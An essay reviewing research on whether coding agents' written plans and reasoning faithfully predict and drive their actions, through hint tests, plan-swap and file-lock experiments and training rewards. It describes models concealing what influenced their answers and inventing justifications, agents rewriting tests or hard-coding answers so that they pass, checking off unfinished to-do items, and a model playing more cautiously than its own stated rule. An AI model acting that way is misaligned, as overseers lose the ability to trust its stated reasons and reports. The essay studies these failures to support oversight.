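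Some of the longer answers are a closer parallel to written plans. In one case, the hint pointed to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. In its visible answer, it then defended the hinted option by arguing that diabetics produce more dilute urine, an argument absent from its reasoning. Young gives no rate for such invented justifications, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the models that usually did mention the hint. But a coding agent could similarly choose a date library because a file in the repository recommends it, then justify the choice in its plan by telling the user that the library handles time zones better.

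A coding agent gets much of its information from files and command output, and models seem especially likely not to mention when information from these sources influences them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The researchers also gave the models evidence of the user's leanings, putting the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They then examined the answers that followed those leanings.

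In every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the evidence of the user's leanings came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer those leanings from raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, than when they had a summary. Source code is also mostly raw material, although none of the requests in the experiment were for code.

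Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. They measured how often answers followed the user's leanings without a recorded decision to do so. The gap in this rate between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four. A coding agent asked to list everything that shaped its plan may well leave something out.

### Whether an explanation helps a reader predict

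A plan that omits an influence on the agent's choice can still predict its actions just as well. If the agent in the example above plans to install the date library and then does so, the plan was accurate, even though the reason it gave was false. Hint tests would count the omission against the model because they measure whether the text names what caused an answer. They don't measure whether a reader could forecast the model's next action, since the model has already answered and takes no further action.

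An agent's motive matters more when the work doesn't go as planned. Suppose two agents both plan to change the expiry time in session.py and run the tests. One is trying to stop the website from logging people out, and the other is mainly trying to get the tests to pass. If the tests pass, their edits may be identical. If a test fails, the first agent is more likely to look for another cause, and the second might rewrite the test. A reader could predict this difference from the agents' motives but not from their plans, which are the same.

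Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested directly whether explanations help with prediction. A model answered a question, such as whether a particular patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw a similar case that differed in one or two details and predicted how the first model would answer. It made this prediction both with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as follows:

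normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which means the explanation eliminates a net 30% of the predictor's errors. The accuracy without the explanation corresponds to the baseline forecast for a plan.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. But all five predictors were wrong after seeing roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a driving dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

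Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements were nearly as useful. For the Claude 4.5 family, the gain was 30.2% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% with the replacements. So most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the case, and only a little from information about itself that only the model had. If plans work similarly, a plan written by another capable model might predict an agent's edits almost as well as the agent's own plan.

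These were yes-or-no questions about structured records, and the results for open-ended tasks are worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and finds that explanations from two Qwen models, one of them very large, gave predictors no advantage over the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Coding is closer to these tasks than to medical classification. But a plan states what the agent intends to do, while these predictors had to infer from an explanation of one answer how the model would respond to a different prompt.

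### Two steps in a game of poker

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separately examines whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether the model acts on that decision. For a coding agent, the corresponding questions are whether the plan follows from the hidden reasoning and whether the edits follow the plan.

Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-Reasoner each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em in a simulator. Each table had four copies of the same model with different instructions. One copy had to think step by step, write its decision on a labeled line, and then give its action in a format the simulator could execute.

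The measured rate of mismatches between stated decisions and actions depended on how Wang identified the decision. Searching the free text for phrases such as "should raise" gave mismatches in 26.4% of Haiku's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini's. Using the labeled line instead gave rates of 0.7% and 1.8%. The phrase search took the last match, which was often the wrong one because a player may mention several actions while weighing its options. The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, only the labeled line was usable. The mismatch rate was 1.4%, but only 62% of its responses included the line.

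Part of Haiku's improvement may come from a change of prompt, because the width of Wang's confidence intervals suggests that the 0.7% figure comes mostly from a separate run with a stricter answer format. Gemini's drop from 22.0% to 1.8% is probably the cleaner comparison, and it is still very large.

Someone scoring a coding plan could easily make the same mistake. A plan may name a file that the agent intends only to read or to leave alone. A program that counts every named file as a predicted edit will then wrongly report that the agent departed from its plan. Users can reduce this problem by asking the agent to end its plan with a labeled list of the files it will change and the commands it will run.

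To study the link between reasoning and decision, Wang had every player write out four labeled lines. One gave its equity (its estimated chance of winning the pot), and another gave the pot odds (the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after paying it). The other two restated a rule and gave a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The simulator estimated the true equity and applied nearly the same rule to get a reference action. Haiku's decisions matched the reference 62.1% of the time. Wang then sorted the errors that had all four lines intact:

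| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with all four lines | 653 | 466 |
| Equity estimate was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Misapplied its own stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |

In one misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just restated required a raise at any equity above 0.217. Haiku called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength." Wang doesn't claim the rule is good poker, but the call is still a misapplication because it contradicts Haiku's own numbers and its own statement of the rule. Misapplications made up 11.3% of all Haiku's fully labeled decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

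All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious, so they probably didn't come from an inability to compare two numbers. Wang tested this by telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the quality of the hand. The share of decisions that misapplied the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still too cautious. Putting a version of the rule in the prompt without asking for written work did not reliably improve play in any of the three models.

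Because this bias is consistent, someone who knew that Haiku tends to play safe could predict its actions better than someone who applied its stated rule to its numbers. The decision line was a better guide than either approach. By analogy, a user who sees both an agent's findings and its plan should expect the agent to follow the plan where the two conflict. The plan may still be bad. An agent could note that a file is generated automatically, restate the project's rule against editing such files, and then plan to edit it anyway. The plan would then accurately predict a mistake, which the user could catch before approving the plan.

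### From one decision to a long plan

The near-perfect match between decision and action in poker probably doesn't extend to whole coding plans. Haiku chose from four basic moves and wrote its decision immediately before acting, so it received no new information in between. A coding agent may carry out the last step of a plan hours after writing it, when it has read many more files and seen tests fail.

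If each step of a ten-step plan had Haiku's 0.7% mismatch rate from poker, the agent would carry out the whole plan as written about 93% of the time. Oota and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B did so only 6% of the time on plans of about that length. Even allowing for the different models and for errors in matching steps to actions, the poker rate is not a sensible estimate of the chance of a mismatch at each step of a plan.

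The poker result is better evidence about the short remarks agents make as they work. An agent's remark that it will now edit session.py, followed immediately by a tool call, is much like a decision line followed by a move. A user watching the session can reasonably expect the edit to follow, but has little time to object because the remark comes only one action ahead.

The model would be doing something closer to planning if it wrote down, before any shared cards appeared, how it intended to play the entire hand. Each new card, like a test result in coding, would sometimes give it a good reason to change course. Researchers could count how often the model departed from its strategy and how often the new card justified the departure. They could also edit the strategy before play began to see whether the model's moves changed with it, as other researchers have cut short or altered a chain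 of thought to see whether the answer changes.

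## How a plan kept in the context affects later actions

Once a coding agent starts work, its plan is usually just text in the context. Before each action, the model processes the plan again, along with the results of its latest actions and any new reasoning.

A plan can also keep affecting the work indirectly. If it mentions session.py, the agent will probably open that file early. The file's contents then stay in the context and may lead the agent to edit the file even if someone deletes the plan. This makes it hard to tell how much an agent still depends on a plan after the first few steps.

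Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tried to measure how a plan kept in the context affects later actions in a text simulation of household chores. They had an agent write a plan and act, then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan and the request for it removed. Before each action, they compared the model's internal activity in the two versions. With Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the same direction of activity. The agent's later remarks could repeat parts of the plan in both versions, so the drop doesn't show that the model had stopped using it. In a smaller, exploratory set of runs with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time.

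In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened the context during the run. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% when the harness kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the plan. Mehta and Datta did not keep results for each task, so these figures have no error bars, but there is no sign that the plan could replace the rest of the history. A coding agent whose harness clears the context once the plan is approved is better off than this agent, because it can reread the repository.

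An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that repeating a plan matters in coding. When they put their standard bug-fixing plan back into the context every five steps, all four models resolved more issues. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as they did without the reminders.

### Ways to test a plan's influence

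Many tests of whether written reasoning matters go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by Lanham and colleagues. They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. Researchers can do much the same to a plan:

| Test | What the researcher does | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the plan or one of its steps | The agent may take the same steps out of habit |
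| Truncate | Keeps only the first part of the plan | The agent may work out the rest for itself |
| Corrupt | Replaces a step with a wrong one | The agent may notice the mistake |
| Swap | Substitutes a workable plan from another run | The plans may have most of their steps in common |
| Resample | Has the model write a step again many times and continue from each version | Later choices also vary from run to run |

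Deleting a plan is the simplest way to test its influence, but it can badly understate that influence. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer-service and office tasks that let them start by looking up either of two useful records. One plan put record A first, and a nearly identical plan put record B first. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A plan, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% with the B plan.

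Someone who only deleted the A plan would have found an effect of 6 percentage points and might have concluded that the agent hardly used it. Swapping the plans had an effect of 91 points. The two figures are consistent, because the effect of a swap is the effect of deleting the A plan plus the difference between having no plan and having the B plan:

P(A | plan A) − P(A | plan B) = [P(A | plan A) − P(A | no plan)] + [P(A | no plan) − P(A | plan B)]

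The last term is large here because the agent usually chose A even without a plan. In a separate sample of tasks, Li and colleagues reversed the order in which an account listed its records. Luna's rate of choosing A without a plan fell from 96.7% to zero, so the effect of deleting the A plan rose from 3 percentage points to 100. Swapping the plans had an effect of 100 points in both orders.

These results suggest that a plan can strongly affect what agents do even when it seems only to match their habits. They are indirect evidence about coding, since the researchers supplied the plans and mostly measured one early lookup, before the agents had received much new information. The effect was smaller on the office and travel tasks, at 67 to 69 points. Changing the lookup had no clear effect on whether the agents completed the retail and airline tasks.

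Liu and colleagues' coding agents followed a plan less closely when it conflicted with an established habit. In one condition, the plan told them to patch the code first and write a test that reproduced the bug afterward. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, but Devstral-small continued to reproduce the bug first. In another condition, the plan omitted reproduction. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini then reproduced bugs less consistently than they did without a plan, so leaving a step out of a plan can make an agent less likely to take it. This is somewhat encouraging for users who delete a risky step before approving a plan, though the agent may still take the step.

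### The file-lock experiment

An agent's actions depend on both its plan and what it learns later, and the two can conflict. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this conflict in a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and leave the report locked.

The agent saw every lock's value at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggled the lock on a random file. The job reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out whether that file was locked from the starting values and later events, or use a turn to check it.

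The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. The commands and announcements always stayed, so removing the earlier reasoning never removed the evidence. The main measure was the violation rate, the share of attempts to move or delete a log file or the report that targeted a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were:

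| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept in the prompt | Violation rate, 8 turns | Violation rate, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Visible replies | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Fresh reasoning prevented most violations, even when the model could not see any of its earlier reasoning. In the eight-turn episodes, keeping the earlier reasoning as well made no clear difference. In the longer episodes, it lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Qwen3.5-9B had a violation rate of 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

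Earlier text was more useful to a model that could not reason afresh. In a separate test on saved decisions, keeping all the earlier text reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions. Part of this reduction came from the model being more cautious and attempting fewer moves.

### When a note goes out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi then tested what happens when earlier text is no longer true. They found 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then told the model that the lock had been toggled, which meant the file was now locked. With its notes in view but no new reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were removed. The outdated notes therefore caused many of the mistakes.

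Fresh reasoning reduced the number of unsafe moves from 31 to 21, but the model was still wrong in more than a quarter of the cases. Qwen3.5-9B made 17 unsafe moves without reasoning. When it reasoned, it often checked the lock first.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the same file had changed at least once before, and the model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an earlier one. They labeled each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4," and told the model that each was a separate event. In a new comparison, this halved unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels had no clear effect without reasoning and made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

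These notes differ from plans because they mostly recorded the state of the files, but a plan also relies on facts that can change. Suppose an agent plans to change the expiry time in session.py, and a colleague moves that setting to config.py while the agent is working. If the agent doesn't reconsider, it may edit session.py as planned. A user who relied on the plan would then have predicted the edit correctly, but the fix would be wrong. If the agent does reconsider, it may edit config.py instead, which makes the fix better but the original plan a less accurate forecast.

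Fresh reasoning seems to sometimes improve an agent's work while making its plan a less reliable guide to what it will do. If so, users should expect more departures from plans after surprising results, and an agent that never departs from its plans may be failing to notice those results. The evidence is limited because both models are small and come from one developer, and the task involves four files and a handful of commands. Most tests of outdated notes also added the announcement artificially and examined only the next command. A coding agent has far more to keep track of, and its harness may summarize or remove the evidence that a plan is out of date.

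Reasoning at every step also doesn't guarantee that an agent will reconsider its plan. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined agents doing scientific work such as running molecular simulations and identifying chemicals. In 68% of the runs, the agent at some point gathered evidence and then proceeded without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. A language model labeled the runs. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current coding agents may do better. Still, a coding agent could read a test result that undermines its plan and keep following it.

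### Actions follow the latest reasoning

If an agent reasons before every action, both its plan and that reasoning can affect what it does, and the two may conflict. Mouseli and Moayedi tested how strongly the reasoning affects the action. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, had the model write reasoning for each history, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

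With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the other history, where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, nearly as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when it really was unlocked. The correct information was in the prompt throughout, but the model mostly acted on the reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs.

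The two models' results differed when the file's lock had changed since the start. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning, so its action seemed to depend much less on the swapped text in this version of the task.

Other tests suggest which parts of the reasoning matter. On 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 49% without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an equally long row of dots gave no comparable improvement. An accurate table of every file's lock and location reduced the rate only to 32%, and the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Editing only the sentences about locks in finished reasoning changed the decision to move a file in just one pair. The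 model seemed to follow the reasoning's conclusions about what to do more than the supporting facts.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with gpt-oss-20b in a task where it had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid. When they inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision and forced the model to choose a move immediately, its choice followed the inserted reasoning.

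These results suggest that a coding agent's plan often influences its edits through the reasoning that precedes them. If the agent reminds itself that the next step is to change session.py, the plan will probably have a strong effect. If the agent instead concludes that session.py is the wrong file, the plan may have little effect, even though it is still in the context.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and steps that matter

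How much written text constrains a model also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They then checked whether the final answer was wrong. For the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, the results were:

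| Type of question | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after the corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The pattern remained when Jia and Mu made only numerical changes, even though the kinds of error had differed between these question sets and could have explained part of it. Wrong answers rose from 3.9% on grade-school math to 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. A reasoning-trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was less likely to carry the errors through, and its gap between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

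If plans behave similarly, an agent might fix a simple bug correctly even when its plan names the wrong file, because it would have found the right one without the plan. On a difficult change to an unfamiliar program, it might carry out the plan despite a similar mistake. Reviewing the plan would then matter most on hard tasks, where the user is also least likely to spot the mistake. However, the experiments involve short answers and no tools, while a coding agent can discover from a failed test that a step was wrong.

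*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the logic of a GPT-4o agent's first reasoning step, had the agent continue from there, and used another model to compare the new answer with the original. It counted a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same despite the contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, but it still reached its original conclusion.

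Khanzadeh interprets the high rates as evidence that the reasoning is mostly theater, but the agent often noticed the contradiction later in its reasoning and corrected it, which is a sensible response to a false premise. The result shows only that one false step was not enough to change the answer. The rest of the reasoning may still have been useful. The numbers are also shaky, because the paper describes 500 queries but bases its overall violation rate of 77% on 30 traces, which are too few to produce all three of the rates by subject. Still, the contrast between mathematics and familiar facts fits Jia and Mu's broader finding that models ignore written steps more readily when they can get the answer another way.

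It would help users to know which steps of a plan the outcome depends on, but this may be hard to tell from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's solution to a math problem. They had the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in how often the model reached its original final answer:

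advantage = P(same answer | earlier steps and this step) − P(same answer | earlier steps)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and went back to check. The first check didn't change the probability of its final answer. In the second, which looked much the same, the model found a sign error, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps by reading them did better than simple guessing but fell well short of what was possible, especially when the final answer was correct.

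These were small Qwen3 models solving math problems, and the steps of a plan differ more obviously in importance than two remarks about checking for errors. For example, "delete the old table" is clearly more consequential than "update the comments." But a user may still not be able to tell whether deleting a step would change the agent's behavior. The agent may do what an important-looking step describes even without that step, and a brief remark about where to store a setting may determine half of the edits.

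### Swapping plans between coding runs

Liu and colleagues changed a generic plan on real coding tasks, and Li and colleagues swapped specific plans on non-coding tasks. A more direct test of a coding agent's own plans would swap specific, approved plans between matched runs on real coding tasks and measure how the agent's edits change.

The researcher would start with requests that have at least two reasonable solutions. For the website that needs password resets, the agent might plan in one run to store each reset token in the database, which requires a migration (a scripted change to the database's structure). In another run, it might plan to put a signed token in the reset link, which requires no migration. The researcher would save the plan from each run, along with the files and command output the agent had gathered, before the agent made any edits.

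Each plan would then go into both saved contexts in place of the original plan, and the agent would carry out the task many times in each of the four combinations. One outcome to measure is how often it adds the migration. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison would work:

| | Plan with the migration | Plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context from the first run | 90% | 30% |
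| Context from the second run | 70% | 10% |

Changing the plan accounts for 60 of the 80 points between 90% and 10%, and changing the material gathered beforehand accounts for the other 20. Without the swaps, the researcher would see only the 90% and the 10%. Both plans would look like accurate forecasts, and the researcher could mistakenly credit the plan's text with the whole difference. If the plans had no causal influence, the two numbers in each row would be the same, however well the original plans had predicted the edits.

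The measure could cover all the edits by taking the files that only one plan names and comparing how often the agent changes them under each plan. Files that both plans name would not help, since swapping the plans doesn't change what the agent has been told about them. Runs with no plan would also help, by showing what the agent does by default, as would runs with a reworded version of the original plan, in case the agent reacts to unfamiliar wording rather than to a different method.

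While exploring, an agent may say that it intends to use the database, and that remark in the saved context would contradict the swapped plan. Removing such remarks would make the plan's influence easier to isolate, but the researcher would have to edit both contexts in the same way. Mehta and Datta found that removing reasoning from only one of two otherwise matched histories changed the model's internal activity before the plan appeared.

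*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how chance differences between runs can mislead researchers who compare altered runs with one original run. In its four-step toy example, the first step has no effect on the outcome and the second is decisive. If the researcher redoes the first step and reruns everything after it, the second step may also come out differently. On average, the first step then appears to have exactly the same effect as the second. In the plan-swap experiment, restarting the agent as often with its original plan as with the swapped one would avoid this problem, because chance would affect both sets of runs alike.

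Mahale also considers reusing the same random choices in both versions, so that only the altered step differs. This method correctly gives the useless step an effect of zero, but in about one run in ten it also gives the decisive step an effect of zero, because that step's direct and indirect effects cancel out. A plan could similarly change the steps an agent takes without changing the final files, which is a reason to record commands as well as edits.

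A second version of the experiment could test outdated plans. Once the plan is approved, the researcher would make a realistic change that undermines one step, such as moving a setting to another file, and leave clear evidence of the change in the repository. Running the agent with different amounts of reasoning would show whether more reasoning makes it more likely to correct the step and to tell the user about the correction.

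## How training may strengthen or weaken the link between plan and execution

A plan in the context influences an agent's edits largely through the reasoning the model writes before it acts. How often that reasoning refers back to the plan probably depends in part on what the model's training rewarded. Most of the evidence on this comes from agents that search the web or operate phones, so applying it to coding plans is an inference.

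### What an outcome reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the developer gives the model a task in an isolated copy of a repository and has it produce several trajectories. A grader, often a set of tests, scores each result. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then makes the better trajectories more likely and the worse ones less likely. This adjustment usually covers all the text the model wrote, including any plan. In the simplest case,

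R = outcome

where the outcome is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A developer who also wanted the agent to keep to its plan could use

R = outcome + λ·match

where match is a score from 0 to 1, such as F1 for the planned files, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose an agent twice attempts to fix the website that logs its users out. Both times it plans to edit session.py and add a test in test_session.py. In the first trajectory it does that. In the second it edits cookies.py instead of session.py and still adds the test. Both fixes work. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are:

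| Trajectory | Outcome | Match (F1) | R = outcome | R = outcome + 0.2·match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Edits cookies.py instead | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |

The outcome reward is the same for both trajectories. It also makes the model slightly more likely to write a plan about session.py and then edit a different file.

Over many attempts, though, an outcome reward can still favor following plans if doing so raises the success rate. Let p be the chance of passing and m the average match. Following the plan earns more on average when

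p(follow) − p(depart) + λ·[m(follow) − m(depart)] > 0

With λ = 0, only the success rates matter, so the model should learn to follow its plans where that helps it pass and depart from them otherwise. With λ = 0.2 and the match scores above, departing from the plan increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. With λ = 1, the threshold is 50 percentage points.

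### What one developer discloses

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is unusually specific about how a company trained a coding agent. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its Composer 2 model in the same harness that its customers use. It rewarded the model for correct, succinct code that followed good engineering practice, with further rewards for coding style and communication. It also penalized the model for misusing tools, for example by starting a to-do list and not finishing the items on it.

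That last penalty is a partial match reward. It discourages the agent from skipping items on its list but has no obvious effect on whether it does unlisted work. An agent could avoid the penalty by finishing its items, by listing fewer of them or, if the grader relies on the list's checkmarks, by checking them off before they are done.

Cursor also penalizes the model for length, counting its thinking, tool calls, final messages and turns. The penalty rises most steeply at first, so the same extra work is penalized more on an easy task than on a hard one. Under such a rule, a plan lowers the penalty only if it saves more work than it takes to write, and an agent has a small incentive not to reopen a question it settled in its plan. Both effects are inferences from the formula, and Cursor doesn't report either.

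These details describe one model and don't show how Anthropic, OpenAI or other developers reward plans. Any of them might use a match term without publishing it.

### Plans the model needs and plans it writes for a reader

Outcome rewards can make a model better at using its own notes. When a Composer 2 run outgrows its context window, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to the summaries as well as the actions, so training discourages summaries that lose critical information. This method consistently produced fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than compressing the history with a separate prompt.

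A plan could benefit in the same way if the model had to rely on it, for instance because the harness cleared the context before the edits began. Trajectories with a clear, usable plan would then succeed more often, and training would reinforce both writing such plans and consulting them. The plan would causally influence the agent's actions and would probably predict them to some extent.

This pressure is much weaker if everything the agent learned while planning stays in the context. The agent can then succeed while ignoring its plan, and the reward reinforces the plan along with the rest of the agent's output. The pressure is also weak if a grader reads and scores the plan separately, because the model can then earn the reward with a plan that sounds thorough. Training on human approval could have a similar effect. In all of these cases, the model loses reward for departing from its plan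 only if the departure makes the tests fail.

Liu and colleagues found some signs that training teaches particular workflows more than a general habit of following plans. Their agents' average compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks are harder and less likely to have appeared in training data. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for reasoning, followed the standard plan less closely than the other three models, including DeepSeek-V3, which was not. The researchers recommend training models to follow whatever plan they receive instead of building one workflow into them. This evidence is again indirect, because the agents were given plans written by people.

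### How rewarding a match can go wrong

When training rewards a model for agreement between its plan and its actions, the model can score higher by changing either one to fit the other. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACT* that a model can earn this reward by adapting its plan to justify a wrong action, or by consistently carrying out a flawed plan.

The first of these may be an improvement for a user who only wants a forecast. If an agent will make a test pass by hard-coding the answer, a plan that states this is more useful than one that describes a proper fix, because the user can reject it. Vagueness is a worse problem. As with scoring, a generous grader can match a plan to "update the relevant files" with almost any edit.

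Giving vague text a middling score doesn't remove the incentive to write it. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, reward phone-operating agents partly for acting as their reasoning says they will, and give generic reasoning a neutral score. Neutral would be 0 on their scale from −1 to 1, or 0.5 after they rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A coding agent scored this way would do better to write a generic plan if it expected a specific one to score below 0.5. This would happen mostly on hard tasks, where a specific plan is most informative.

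The opposite danger is that training makes the agent too rigid. An agent that discovers a wrong clock on the server should drop its plan to edit session.py, but a large λ would sharply reduce its reward for doing so. Choosing a small λ may not prevent this, because many developers use GRPO, a method that divides each trajectory's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the two trajectories in the earlier example make up the whole group, their outcomes are equal and only the match differs, so the division gives them scores of about +0.7 and −0.7 whether λ is 0.2 or 0.01. Cursor leaves out this division because it can greatly magnify small differences in behavior when every attempt is equally correct.

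A reward term for matching the plan may also be easier to learn than the task. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) finds that rewards for correct format and syntax rise quickly and level off, while the reward for passing tests stays low and noisy. Without careful weighting, the easy terms can dominate. An agent might likewise find it much easier to keep to a short, cautious plan than to fix the bug.

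In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching, and rewarded them when their reasoning matched their plans. The agent lists sub-questions before it searches, and the reward measures how many words each sub-question shares with the agent's reasoning at that step. In one version, training collapsed around step 90 because the model had begun copying the plan's text into its reasoning. Giving full credit for any overlap above 0.25 prevented this. Removing the match reward lowered scores on multistep questions by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, so the reward seemed to help.

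However, Qian and colleagues count the match only when the answer receives no credit, so a trajectory that reaches the right answer gets the same reward whether it follows the plan or abandons it. Their measure also compares text with text. A coding agent could satisfy such a measure by repeating its plan before each edit and then editing something else, so a match reward for code should use the diff and the command log.

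### Training one side at a time

Cai and colleagues' method, PACT, determines whether the plan or the action needs to change. Their agents operate phone apps, and each plan states only the next intended action. An agent might say it will tap a plus button, then launch an app instead. Ordinary outcome training penalizes the whole response, even if the plan was correct. PACT compares the plan and the action with a known correct action. If only the action was wrong, it removes the penalty from the words that state the plan and trains the model to prefer the correct action after the same reasoning.

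| Training | Tasks completed, of 116 | Actions matching the stated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 70 | 83.7% |
| Also corrects wrong actions, without checking the plan | 71 | 80.0% |
| PACT | 80 | 89.7% |

The middle row shows that training can make an agent's actions slightly more successful while making its stated plans a worse guide to those actions. That agent's match rate fell further, from 86.4% to 78.5%, in a second test that gave the agents step-by-step instructions.

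The researchers also compared PACT with a version that corrected the same errors but didn't protect the plan. On 24 screens where both versions acted as planned, the plan was right 18 times with PACT and 13 times without the protection, so agreement between plan and action was alone a poor sign of quality. Coding agents are harder to train this way because a bug may have many acceptable fixes and a plan covers many steps, so there is often no single correct action to compare with.

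Another approach is to fix the plans in advance. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) first trains a research agent's planner and generates its plans, then trains a separate component by rewarding it for carrying them out and writing a good report. The second component can't increase its reward by making the plan vaguer, but it could still learn to follow a bad plan too faithfully.

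*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of these ideas called training for self-consistency. It adds a weighted consistency term, much like the λ·match term above, to the usual training objective. The paper distinguishes self-description, which changes what a model says about itself to fit its behavior, from self-alignment, which changes its behavior to fit what it says. Suppose an agent tends to rewrite the login page after promising to leave it alone. Self-description would train it to include the rewrite in its plan, and self-alignment would train it to leave the page alone. Both would make the plan a better predictor of the agent's actions, but a user who had forbidden the change would need self-alignment.

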